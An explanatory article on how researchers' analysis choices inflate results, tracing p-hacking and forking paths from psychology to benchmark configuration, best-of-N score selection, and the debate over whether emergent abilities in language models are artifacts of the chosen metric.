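# Researcher degrees of freedom in the evaluation of language models

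## From false positives in psychology to benchmark scores

Researcher degrees of freedom are the choices that a researcher is free to make in designing, running, analysing and reporting a study, such as how many people to test, which measurements to keep and which comparison to publish. Usually more than one choice is defensible. The term comes from psychology, where three researchers used it in 2011 to explain how honest experimenters could find statistical support for false claims.

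Language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, raise the same problem. Developers and academics compare them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. They use the scores to argue, for example, that one model is better than another, that a training method works, or that models can or cannot reason. Each score depends on decisions about questions, wording, software settings and arithmetic. Language model researchers often report no significance test and compete on the size of the score, so the problem takes a different form than in psychology. The basic mechanism is the same, though, and is easiest to see in psychology, where researchers have measured how much damage each choice does.

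### False positives from ordinary choices

Experimental psychologists commonly judge a result by its p-value, the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were no real effect. By convention, a p-value below .05 counts as statistically significant. An experimenter who tests a non-existent effect should therefore get a significant result, a false positive, about one time in twenty.

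Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, argued that the true rate of false positives was far higher than the nominal 5%. They also ran a real experiment that supported an impossible claim, that listening to a song makes people younger. Twenty undergraduates at the University of Pennsylvania listened either to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or to "Kalimba", an instrumental piece that came free with Windows 7. They then gave their birth dates and their fathers' ages. After adjustment for father's age, those who had heard the Beatles were 20.1 years old on average and the others 21.5 (p = .040), a difference that met the field's usual standard for statistical significance.

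The data were real and the test was legitimate, but the report was incomplete. The researchers had tested 34 students, including a third group that listened to a children's song, which they dropped. They checked the results after about every ten participants and had not decided in advance when to stop. They also collected many possible control variables besides father's age, including mother's age, political orientation and the square root of 100. Without the adjustment for father's age, the gap between the groups shrank to 0.9 years (20.3 against 21.2) and the p-value rose to .33.

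To measure how much such freedoms matter in general, Simmons and colleagues simulated experiments with no true effect, so every significant result was a false positive. The basic design had two groups of 20 observations each. For each scenario, they drew 15,000 samples and counted how often at least one of the permitted analyses was significant.

| What the simulated researcher may do | False positives at p < .05 | False positives at p < .01 |
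|---|---|---|
| Use either of two outcome measures, or their average | 9.5% | 2.2% |
| Add ten observations per group if the first test fails | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Control for gender, or for its interaction with the treatment | 11.7% | 2.7% |
| Run three conditions and report any two, or all three | 12.6% | 2.8% |
| Outcome measures and extra observations together | 14.4% | 3.3% |
| The same two, plus gender | 30.9% | 8.4% |
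| All four | 60.7% | 21.5% |

The combined rate rises so steeply because the options multiply. Three outcome measures, two sample sizes, three treatments of gender and four comparisons of conditions allow up to 72 analyses of a single experiment. If those 72 tests were independent, at least one would reach significance about 97 percent of the time. The actual rate is lower, at 60.7 percent, because the tests reuse the same data and their results are correlated. Similar overlap also limits the gain from repeated tries on benchmarks.

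The paper blamed ambiguity about the right choice and the wish for a publishable result, not bad faith. In roughly 30 articles from one leading journal, researchers who discarded reaction times as "too fast" set the cutoff anywhere from 100 to 300 milliseconds, at the fastest 2.5 percent, or at two standard deviations from the mean. None of these rules is wrong, so researchers can choose the one whose result they prefer. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2018) recalled that many researchers, themselves included, had readily admitted to dropping measures, conditions or participants to reach significance. They wrote that everyone had thought this was wrong in the way that jaywalking is wrong, but the simulations persuaded them that it was closer to robbing a bank. After the paper appeared, they named the behaviour p-hacking, meaning trying several analyses and reporting one that reaches significance.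 As a remedy, they proposed six disclosure requirements for authors.

Researchers still disagree about how common the worst case is. In *False False Positive Psychology*, a 2021 post on the blog Replication Index, the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack pointed out that no single practice in the simulations pushed the false-positive rate above 12.6 percent. The rate reached 60.7 percent only when all four were combined, and Schimmack thought that using all four in every study would be hard to distinguish from fraud. Schimmack also simulated the design of the song experiment, with three conditions, two outcome measures, ten control variables and repeated additions of participants. The result was significant in 77 percent of 10,000 runs, but only about 6 percent of those significant results had a p-value below .01, so a threshold of .01 would have excluded nearly all of them. Schimmack used p-values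 in highly cited articles by eminent social psychologists to estimate the risk that a significant finding is false. The estimate was about 15 percent, with a margin of error that extended up to 47 percent.

This is a fair objection to the idea that most of psychology is false, but it doesn't change the simulated rates. One freedom that a reader cannot see still more than doubles the false-positive rate, from 5 to 12.6 percent. Schimmack also argues that researchers often use questionable practices on effects that are real but small, which exaggerates the effect instead of producing a false positive. Schimmack cites a large replication project for the estimate that these practices inflated effect sizes by more than 100 percent. Exaggeration is the main concern for language models because the field competes on the size of scores.

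### Forking paths

Gelman and Loken (2013) argue in *The garden of forking paths* that even a single analysis can mislead in the same way if its details depend on the data, because with different data, the same researcher would have chosen a different and equally reasonable analysis.

In Gelman and Loken's notation, y is the data and φ is the set of analysis choices, such as which observations to exclude and which variables to control for. A researcher who fixes φ beforehand computes T(y; φ), and the p-value is valid. A researcher who goes fishing computes the test under many versions of φ and reports the best result. A third researcher, between these two, computes T(y; φ(y)), a single test with φ chosen after seeing y. Gelman and Loken thought most researchers did this. When critics raised the issue, researchers took it as an accusation of fishing and truthfully denied it, as if the only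 alternative were a plan fixed in advance.

One of their examples is an imaginary study of whether Democrats do better on a mathematics problem when it is about health care, and Republicans when it is about the military. If the predicted pattern appeared only among men, the researcher could explain that men are more ideological, and if it appeared only among women, that women are more sensitive to context. The researcher must also decide where to divide a seven-point scale of party identification and what to do with independents. Each outcome could lead the researcher to a different sensible analysis that seems to confirm the hypothesis, even if the researcher never runs the others.

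Gelman and Loken argued that anyone who relies on a p-value has to consider what they would have done with other data, including tests they never performed, because a p-value is already a statement about data that never occurred. They added that forking paths do little harm where real differences are large, samples are big and measurements are precise. By that standard, the argument matters much more for a one-point lead on a few hundred questions than for a model's improvement from 20 to 80 percent on thousands.

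### The steps behind a benchmark score

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, describes the usual evaluation procedure. Government evaluators from ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Singapore, wrote it. The guide begins with the construct, meaning the ability to be measured, and then covers items, prompts, querying and scoring. A team measuring a model's mathematical ability is free to choose between options at every stage.

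The team first chooses the test items. "Mathematics" could mean school word problems, competition questions or proofs, and public benchmarks exist for all of these. The team may run a whole benchmark or a subset, and may remove questions that look faulty. It then writes the prompt, the text that the model receives along with each question. The prompt may include worked examples, and may ask for step-by-step reasoning or only for the answer. In a multiple-choice test, it also lists the options in some order.

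Next the team chooses how the model generates its answers. A language model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the software usually draws from those probabilities at random. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely pieces. A number called the seed fixes the random draws, so the same model can give different answers to the same question when the seed changes. The team also decides the length at which the software cuts off an answer and how many times to ask each question.

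Researchers then choose a metric, the rule that turns outputs into a number. In generation scoring, the software reads the answer from the text the model writes, which requires rules for finding the answer and for deciding whether "0.5" matches "1/2". In likelihood scoring, the software counts the option to which the model gives the highest probability as its answer, regardless of what the model would write. For essays and other open-ended work, many teams use an LLM judge, a second language model that grades the first, so they must choose the judge and write its instructions.

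The team also has choices in how it averages scores. It can weight all questions equally or all subjects equally. If it asked each question several times, it can report the average share of questions solved per attempt (pass@1) or count a question as solved if any attempt succeeded. Finally, the team chooses which rival models to include in the published comparison, whether to run them afresh or copy their scores from elsewhere, and which of its own runs to report.

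Evaluators call the software and settings that run this process a harness. A configuration is one full set of choices about prompt, option order, scoring method and sampling. If each of six steps has three defensible options, there are 729 configurations, and each could give the same model a different score.

Better guidance cannot remove all of this freedom, because some choices involve conflicting purposes. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to grade all models by the same criteria, but it leaves open how far they should standardise prompts. Identical prompts allow a cleaner comparison between models. However, a prompt that suits one model badly reveals little about what that model can do, so an evaluator who wants to find the upper limit of its ability has good reason to adapt the prompt. The Network's guide asks evaluators who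 adjust a protocol between runs to record what they changed, why, and how the results changed.

Forking paths can bias a benchmark comparison without anyone intending it. Suppose a team gets a disappointing score for its new model, reads the outputs, and finds that the scoring software has marked correct answers wrong when they were written as fractions. The team fixes the software, and the score rises by two points. The fix is correct, but the team might not have read the outputs if the first score had been good. Nobody may have read the rival model's outputs either, and those could contain a similar fault. The comparison then favors the team's model, even though the team ran only one final analysis and made no false statement.

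### From p-values to the highest score

A psychologist who p-hacks tries to get a p-value below a threshold, but benchmark papers often have no threshold to meet. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, described a "highest number is best" mentality in which researchers print the top result in bold without necessarily testing whether its lead exceeds chance. Without such a threshold, the equivalent of p-hacking is best-of-N selection, in which researchers test N variants or configurations and report only the highest score.

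A p-hacker can stop once p falls below .05, but a team competing for the top benchmark score gains a little from every further try. The 60.7 percent false-positive rate in the 2011 simulations was striking because the nominal rate was 5 percent, and a benchmark score reported alone has no nominal error rate to compare against. On the other hand, anyone with access to the model and the benchmark can usually repeat an evaluation at modest cost, which is seldom true of an experiment on students.

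Whether a winning score holds up when measured again depends on why it was high. Suppose a team runs ten equally good versions of a model and reports the best score. The winning version was lucky, and its score will tend to fall back towards the average of the ten when someone measures it again. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Picking the top score favours lucky draws, so that score tends to exceed the winner's true performance.

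Suppose the team instead tries ten prompts on one model, and one of the prompts really does suit the model better. Anyone who repeats the test with that prompt will get about the same score, so it is true that the model reaches this score with this prompt. But the score doesn't support a more general claim, such as that the model is better at mathematics than a rival tested with an ordinary prompt. Exposing that error requires tests under other configurations, because repeating the test under the same configuration will only reproduce the score.

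In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) make a related distinction for automated prompt search, in which software generates many prompts and keeps the one that scores best. They distinguish finding the prompt that scored best on the questions used in the search from estimating how well the search procedure's choice will do on new questions. In their experiments on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, the winning prompt's search score could be too optimistic, and in some cases reporting it changed the conclusion about whether the tuned prompt beat the default.

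"Measuring again" needs a definition, however, because a score contains more than one kind of noise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates prediction noise, the variation when a model answers the same questions again, from data noise, the variation that comes from having drawn these questions rather than similar ones. Rerunning the model with a new seed redraws the prediction noise but leaves the data noise unchanged. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in February 2026, makes a corresponding distinction between benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. A version that did well because the 500 questions happened to suit it will do well on them every time, and will lose its advantage only on new questions.

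### How much the best of k gains by luck

The formula for the gain from selecting on noise starts from the standard error, the typical distance between an observed score and the true one. For questions marked right or wrong, Miller gives the standard error as √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the accuracy and n the number of questions, assuming the questions are drawn independently at random from a larger population. With 500 questions and 70 percent accuracy, this is √(0.7 × 0.3/500), or about 2.05 percentage points.

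Take k variants that are equally good, each with true accuracy μ and standard error s, and let the errors of any two variants have correlation r. The score of variant i is then

score_i = μ + s × (√r × Z + √(1 − r) × e_i)

where Z and all the e_i are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Z stands for luck that all the variants share, such as an easy set of questions, and e_i for the luck of variant i alone. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, build their analysis on a split of this kind.

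The true accuracy and the shared luck are the same for every variant, so they have no influence on which one comes out on top. The winner is simply the variant with the largest e_i. Write m_k for the expected value of the largest of k independent standard normal draws. Since Z averages out to zero,

expected highest score = μ + s × √(1 − r) × m_k

The value of m_k is 0 for one variant, about 0.56 for two, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. In the example, the best of ten variants with unrelated errors therefore gains 2.05 × 1.54, or about 3.2 points. With r = 0.5, the factor √(1 − r) is about 0.71, which reduces the gain to 2.2 points. The table gives the expected gain, in percentage points, for other cases with the same 500 questions.

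| Variants tried | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| 20 | 3.8 | 2.7 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 5.1 | 3.6 | 1.6 |

The first few variants bring most of the gain. When r = 0, going from one variant to ten adds 3.2 points, and the next ninety add only 1.9 more. Halving the gain takes four times as many questions, because the standard error falls with the square root of their number. If a team picks the best of ten scores for its own model and runs a rival once, the whole gain is added to its model's apparent lead. A researcher who wants to show that a model is weak, and reports the lowest of ten scores, understates its performance by the same amount.

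The correlation r matters a great deal but is harder to determine than k. Ten runs of one model that differ only in their seeds use the same questions, so they share data noise and differ in prediction noise. Miller gives an example in which the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. In that case, one third of the variance comes from the draw of questions and two thirds from the draw of answers. That implies r = 1/3 between seeds, so picking the best of ten seeds would give about 82 percent of the gain from picking the best of ten unrelated variants.

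Yang and Chen measured the correlation between different models from one family, using five versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, that differed in their final training. The result depended on the method. With all questions pooled, r was 0.90, but it was 0.46 for the plain average of two benchmark accuracies, which is the score a leaderboard would use. That average gives equal weight to GSM8K, with 1,319 mathematics problems, and MMLU, with 14,042 multiple-choice questions, so GSM8K contributes about 91 percent of the chance variation. The versions also resembled one another far less on GSM8K than on MMLU. When Yang and Chen treated whole MMLU subjects, rather than single questions, as the randomly sampled unit, r rose to 0.92. In the 500-question example, the best of ten variants gains 2.3 points if r is 0.46 and 0.9 points if r is 0.92. Even if an outsider knew exactly how many variants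 a company had tried, the correction would still be uncertain by a factor of more than two.

The formula describes an idealised case, because real variants are seldom equally good. When one variant is clearly better than the others, luck has less effect on the result. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated the effect on actual leaderboards by repeatedly drawing subsets of the questions and ranking the models again. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks, two of 173 entries shared the lead at 79.2 percent, and the estimated overstatement was 0.9 points. That is well below the gain for even ten equal and unrelated variants, but it still matters for claims of progress, because 7 of the 13 increases in the benchmark's top score during 2025 were smaller than 0.9 points.

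The same researchers tested directly whether such scores fall on new questions. They split each of 14 benchmarks in half at random 200 times, each time using one half to find the leading model and the other to score it. The leader's average score differed between the halves by 2.38 points, and by 0.73 after their correction. Half a benchmark gives noisier scores than a whole one, so the uncorrected difference overstates the problem for the published rankings. The test also reused the models' existing answers, so it doesn't account for any luck in those answers.

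Much of the ordering on public leaderboards would be uncertain even without selective reporting. Yang and Chen examined 394 pairs of adjacent models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, and found that in 391 of them the higher-ranked model's lead lacked statistical support, even before accounting for hidden variants.

No comparable formula covers the selection of a favourable configuration, since the gain depends on how much the configurations truly differ. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, shows that adding questions to a test does not help, because the usual margin of error shrinks while the effect of having chosen one prompt or one judge stays the same size. In Messing's simulations, 95 percent confidence intervals calculated without accounting for those choices contained the true value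 less often as questions were added, because they narrowed around the result of one configuration. The effect can be small. In Messing's data, MMLU accuracy ranged only from 83.9 to 85.3 percent across four wordings of the prompt.

A winning score usually reflects both luck and configuration. In the 500-question example, suppose that ten prompts differ in true accuracy with a standard deviation of 1.45 points, the same as the standard deviation of each prompt's own luck when r = 0.5. The best observed score will then be about 3.2 points above the average prompt's. On fresh questions, roughly half of that advantage disappears. The other 1.6 points remain whenever the winning prompt is used, but a rival model tested without a similar prompt search has had no chance of a similar gain.

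## Emergent abilities: how the choice of metric shapes the result

Some evaluation choices change the shape of a result as well as its size. From 2022 onwards, researchers argued over whether language models acquire certain abilities suddenly as they get larger, and much of the argument was about the choice of metric. The same answers from the same models could show a sudden jump under one scoring rule and steady progress under another.

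The dispute matters in practice because developers test small models to forecast what larger, more expensive ones will do. If abilities can appear without warning, those tests could miss a dangerous ability.

### Sudden jumps in scores

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On a graph of score against model size, the score stays near random guessing up to some threshold and then rises well above it. Extending the flat part of the curve would not have predicted the rise. They measured size mainly by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, which usually grows with the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model.

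"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" collected dozens of examples, from earlier publications, of abilities that appeared only in larger models. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models until they reached 68 billion. On MMLU, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing on average, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better. On the Word in Context test, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the largest GPT-3 model failed to beat guessing. GPT-3's developers suspected that the model's design was at fault, but Google's PaLM later beat guessing at 540 billion parameters without the major design changes they had suggested.

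Wei and colleagues had already considered the metric as an explanation. They noted that exact match, which gives credit only if the whole answer matches the correct one, could hide gradual progress on long answers. On six tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, they also calculated the cross-entropy loss, which is lower when the model gives the correct answer a higher probability. The loss improved even among small models whose scores stayed near chance. But they thought the metric was an incomplete explanation at best, because jumps also appeared on classification tasks, where the model only has to pick an option.

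### How a smooth improvement can look like a jump

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of the jumps came from the researcher's choice of metric. Their explanation starts from the fact that language models write in tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word, part of a word or a few digits. If each token has a probability p of being right, and an answer has L tokens that must all be right, then

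exact match ≈ p^L

For an answer of L = 10 tokens, raising the per-token accuracy p from 0.90 to 0.99 lifts exact match, p^L, from about 0.35 to 0.90. The expected number of wrong tokens, L(1 − p), falls from 1 to 0.1. The table applies both formulas to other values of p.

| Chance that each token is right | Exact match, 5 tokens | Exact match, 10 tokens | Expected wrong tokens out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
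| 0.50 | 3.1% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.70 | 16.8% | 2.8% | 3 |
| 0.80 | 32.8% | 10.7% | 2 |
| 0.90 | 59.0% | 34.9% | 1 |
| 0.95 | 77.4% | 59.9% | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 95.1% | 90.4% | 0.1 |

Schaeffer and colleagues connected p with model size using scaling laws, the empirical finding that a model's average loss falls smoothly as it grows. If the loss per token is (N/c)^α, where N is the number of parameters and c > 0 and α < 0 are constants, then p = exp(−(N/c)^α), which rises smoothly towards 1 as N grows. The sharp bend appears only when the metric raises p to the power L, and it gets sharper as the answers get longer. Raising p to the power L assumes that errors on different tokens are independent. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged that this is false, but found that the resulting curves resembled the published ones.

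Small test sets make the jump look more abrupt. A model with p = 0.5 gets about one in a thousand ten-token answers right, so on a test of 100 questions it will score zero about nine times in ten. The model then appears to have no ability, although a much larger test would show that it has a little.

Multiple-choice tests involve a different mechanism. A model gets full credit for a question if it gives the correct option the highest probability, and no credit otherwise. With two options, raising that probability from 0.49 to 0.51 moves the score on the question from 0 to 1. The Brier score, which for two options is the squared gap between that probability and 1, moves only from 0.26 to 0.24. This explains a jump on one question, but it only partly answers the objection about classification tasks. A benchmark score averages over many questions, so it will jump only if the correct option becomes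 the most probable on many of them at about the same model size.

### Three tests of the explanation

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested the idea on arithmetic, using the four GPT-3 models then available from OpenAI, which ranged from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers after seeing two worked examples. Under exact match, performance on answers of four or five digits jumped as model size increased. The researchers then scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens to add, delete or replace to correct the answer. By this measure, the models improved smoothly with size.

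"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also reports exact-match results on a larger set of test questions. With the larger set, every model scored above chance, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as predicted by p^L, where p is the per-token accuracy and L is the number of tokens in the answer. This is stronger evidence than the switch to edit distance, because a more lenient metric cannot explain it. However, the evidence that performance improves smoothly with model size comes from only four sizes, and the largest model had 26 times as many parameters as the next largest.

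For other model families, the researchers had to rely on published BIG-Bench results. They reasoned that if the abilities themselves emerged, the jumps should appear under every reasonable metric. For each combination of task, metric and model family, they calculated an emergence score by dividing the gap between the highest and lowest results by the typical change in results from one model size to the next. At most 5 of 39 metrics showed possible emergence. In a separate list that Wei had annotated by hand, jumps appeared under 4 of the 39 metrics, and two of these, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy, accounted for more than 92 percent of the jumps. That percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how many tasks used these two metrics, since a metric that scores most tasks will also produce most of the jumps.

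"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" rescored tasks on which LaMDA's performance jumped under multiple-choice accuracy, and the jumps disappeared under the Brier score. The paper also warned that a search through so many results would turn up some jumps by chance. With at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families, there are some 88,000 combinations (the paper gives a figure of about a million). A survey that collects the most striking curves from these combinations is a form of best-of-N selection.

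Finally, they deliberately produced jumps in image models, where they knew of no earlier reports of sudden abilities. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the share of images with an error below a fixed cutoff, an ability seemed to emerge suddenly. They got similar results with classifiers of handwritten characters by giving credit only when every image in a set was classified correctly. These experiments show that a metric can create a jump, but they don't show how many of the jumps in language models arose that way.

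The paper was influential, and Schaeffer's website lists it as an Outstanding Paper at NeurIPS 2023, a leading machine learning conference. In an article by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, Schaeffer said that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". Schaeffer and colleagues were more cautious in the paper itself, where they wrote that some previously claimed abilities appeared to be mirages and that nothing in their work ruled out real ones.

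### Thresholds that remain under continuous metrics

In the 2023 blog post *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei replied that a smooth curve on some tasks doesn't imply one on all tasks. When models convert the International Phonetic Alphabet into ordinary spelling, even the cross-entropy loss bends sharply at a certain model size. Wei also showed tasks on which metrics that give partial credit rose at the same threshold as exact match.

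Critics of the mirage argument also point to a jump in French-to-English translation scores under BLEU, a metric that gives credit for short runs of words shared with a reference translation. The jump is weaker evidence than it seems, because a metric that gives partial credit is not necessarily smooth. Schaeffer and colleagues showed in simulations that BLEU also changes sharply when the error rate per token changes slightly.

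*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) presents the most detailed counter-evidence. They compared models by pre-training loss (the average error in predicting tokens during the main phase of training) instead of size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, saved copies during training, and tested them on twelve datasets. Copies with the same loss performed about equally well, whatever their size.

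Performance improved steadily from the start on eight datasets. On the other four (MMLU, the Chinese examination benchmark C-Eval, and the mathematics problems of GSM8K in English and Chinese), it stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to climb. The threshold remained when Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics, the probability given to the correct option and the Brier score.

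Du and colleagues had to explain why the Brier score also improved somewhat before the threshold. On a question with four options, a model that always puts all its confidence in option A gets an average Brier score of 1.5, where lower is better. A model that always gives each option a probability of 0.25 scores 0.75, half as much, though neither model has learned anything about the questions. Du and colleagues therefore treat 0.75 as the level of guessing and count only scores below it as progress on the task.

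They applied the same reasoning to the LaMDA results. They suspected that Schaeffer and colleagues had divided the Brier score by the number of options, which would give guessing a score of 0.25 on tasks with two options, 0.1875 with four and 0.16 with five. If so, only the largest LaMDA model beat guessing on the four tasks shown. The smooth curve would then mostly reflect small models becoming less confident in wrong answers, with actual skill appearing only at the end.

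Du and colleagues also rejected the perplexity of the correct option taken alone, a metric that other researchers had used to argue against emergence. Perplexity is a transformation of the loss, and it is low when the model assigns the text a high probability. During training, a model can come to assign higher probabilities to all the options, including the wrong ones. The metric then improves even though the model is no better at distinguishing the correct option from the wrong ones. Performance on multiple-choice questions depends on the probability of the correct option relative to the others.

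These results are good evidence that the choice of metric doesn't explain every threshold, although they support a narrower claim than the original one. Du and colleagues found a point where improvement begins, but scores then climb gradually rather than jump. They used continuous metrics only on the two examination benchmarks. They scored GSM8K by exact match, so the p^L explanation remains possible for the mathematics problems. Other developers also can't assume the same threshold, a loss of 2.2, because the value depends on the training text and on how the software splits it into tokens.

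### Disputed readings of the arithmetic figures

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), challenged the way Schaeffer and colleagues had read their own graphs. One objection was to the logarithmic vertical axis that Schaeffer and colleagues switched to when they showed that small models had some accuracy under exact match. On that scale, a rise from 10 to 100 percent takes up the same space as a rise from 1 to 10 percent. Berti and colleagues point out that accuracy on some arithmetic tasks still went from below 10 percent to nearly 100 percent at the largest model size, and they ask why this shouldn't count as a jump.

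They are right that the jump did not "evaporate", the word used in the original captions. But the main argument was that a smooth change in p would produce this kind of rise. A logarithmic scale is a reasonable way to check that because it makes very small accuracies visible. A better test would compare the predicted and observed accuracies numerically. Berti and colleagues note that the paper offered only a "qualitative" match, with no error bounds or statistical test.

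They also question whether edit distance measures arithmetic at all. The sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724. A model that answers 2724 gets only one digit wrong but is off by 7,000. Edit distance is useful for estimating the error rate per token, which the mechanism requires, but it is a poor measure of how well a model adds.

The survey's last objection is to the BIG-Bench analysis, which counted a result as emergent only if its emergence score exceeded 100. Berti and colleagues would also accept scores between 20 and 100. They give the example of four models that score 5, 10, 20 and 90 percent. Most readers would call this a jump, but its emergence score is only 8.5 (the range of 85 points divided by the median step of 10), which is below even their own cutoff of 20. The emergence score evidently detects jumps poorly when there are only a few model sizes, and the count of 5 metrics out of 39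 depends on where the researcher sets the threshold.

### Matching the metric to the claim

Wei's main reply was that exact match is useful because, for many tasks, it is what developers want to improve. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 may be closer than −2.591, but partial credit for it would be arbitrary and would show little about whether the model can add.

The argument is sound for any task in which one error spoils the whole result. If a model copies a ten-token account number, an increase in p from 0.90 to 0.99 turns a tool that usually fails into one that usually works. The user sees a sudden change, even if nothing sudden happened inside the model. By contrast, each correct sentence in a machine's draft saves some work for the translator who corrects it, so a metric with partial credit measures the benefit more closely.

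*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) makes the same point about comparisons between countries. One metric might show the gap in AI capabilities between the United States and China growing while a similar one shows it shrinking. Which metric is right depends on how much people gain from each measured improvement, so choosing a metric implies a view about how AI capabilities matter.

A claim about what happens inside a model as it grows needs different evidence. An all-or-nothing score is poorly suited to supporting such a claim because it can make gradual progress look like a sudden jump. The evaluation harness can limit the choice of metric, since likelihood scoring supplies the probabilities that a continuous metric needs, while generation scoring may record only right or wrong. A continuous metric can also mislead, as the perplexity of the correct option does when the wrong options become more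 likely too. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, recommends checking whether a jump still appears with a continuous score, a breakdown by difficulty, different prompts and no worked examples. It also recommends looking for measurable changes inside the model that precede the jump.

Wei and Schaeffer could both be right about arithmetic, because usefulness can rise abruptly while the error rate per token falls smoothly. They disagreed more directly about whether jumps can be predicted. Schaeffer and colleagues described the improvement as predictable, but they had explained jumps after the fact. In 2023, Wei had seen no substantial evidence that a smooth metric measured on small models could predict a later jump in exact match or multiple-choice accuracy.

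### Predicting the jumps

Wei's two-step forecast predicts a large model's loss from small models, then converts that loss into a task score. Researchers have since had some success with this method. Berti and colleagues report that Chen and colleagues used it in 2024 with relative errors of about 5 percent for a 7-billion-parameter model and 10 percent for a 13-billion-parameter model. But such forecasts often fail. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed existing data and found that task performance closely followed a linear scaling law in only 39 percent of cases. They also found that apparently harmless changes to the experimental setup could completely change the trend.

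Averaging scores across easy and hard questions can make improvement look sudden. Wu and Lo, as summarised by Berti and colleagues, sorted benchmark questions by difficulty and found that as models grew, they first got worse on hard questions and later improved. On easy questions they improved early, got worse, and then improved again. The two trends cancelled out in the overall score, which stayed flat until both turned upwards. Fitting separate curves to easy and hard questions gave better forecasts than fitting one curve to the average.

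Loss is more closely tied to ability when the training data stay the same. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, cite a 2025 finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models with the same loss on the same data have the same capabilities, even across different sizes and architectures. When the training data differ, models with similar loss can differ in ability. Berti and colleagues describe an experiment by Elhady and colleagues, who gave two copies of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 further training in a new language, such as Basque. One copy saw only the new language, and the other also saw 20 percent English. The two ended with almost identical perplexity in the new language but differed by up to seven points on multiple-choice tests. Du and colleagues had claimed a match only for models trained on the same text, so this result is better read as a limit on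 how far their finding extends than as the direct contradiction Berti and colleagues see.

Even the loss can be hard to forecast from small models. Lourie, Cho and colleagues fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and varied how many combinations of training settings, such as the learning rate, they tried at each size. With 4 combinations, they could see no scaling law. With 64, the law was clear but its forecasts were weak, and they became accurate only with 256. A researcher who tunes small models too little could conclude that they can't be used to forecast the loss of larger ones.

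Some sharp transitions persist under continuous metrics but are still predictable. In another experiment that Berti and colleagues describe, Gu and colleagues mixed invented biographies into a large amount of web text. Below a certain model size, or a certain share of biographies, the models learned almost none of the biographical facts, and the transition also appeared in the loss. The explanation was that a small model has limited capacity and reduces its overall error more by using that capacity for the web text. The minimum frequency a fact needed to be learned fell with model size according to a power law, so Gu and colleagues could estimate in advance which facts a model of a given size would learn.

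Other evidence suggests that some jumps depend on which training runs researchers compare. Sun and Wang examined 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 models on six harder ones. Berti and colleagues report that none of the twelve benchmarks showed a sharp transition when all the models were considered together. Pooling models could hide jumps that occur at different sizes in different families, but differences between random seeds offer a more specific explanation for some jumps. In 2026, Zhao and colleagues trained 200 to 250 small models at each size on synthetic tasks, changing only the seed. Near the size where the ability appeared, the runs fell into two groups, one that mostly failed and one that mostly succeeded. The share of successful runs rose smoothly with size, but the most common outcome switched abruptly from failure to success.

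Zhao and colleagues partly reset two Qwen models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and continued training them with 80 seeds. The runs still formed two groups under a continuous metric, the loss on MMLU questions. Developers of large models can seldom afford more than one run at each size. Depending on the seeds, the same training method could give them a curve that jumps suddenly or one that rises steadily, and they could not tell from either curve how likely the next run is to succeed.

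By late 2026, reviewers of the field agreed that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not others. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, cites sharp transitions in continuous metrics, in the loss on individual examples and in internal representations during single training runs. Researchers still can't say in general which jumps in behaviour reflect a change in a model's internal mechanisms.

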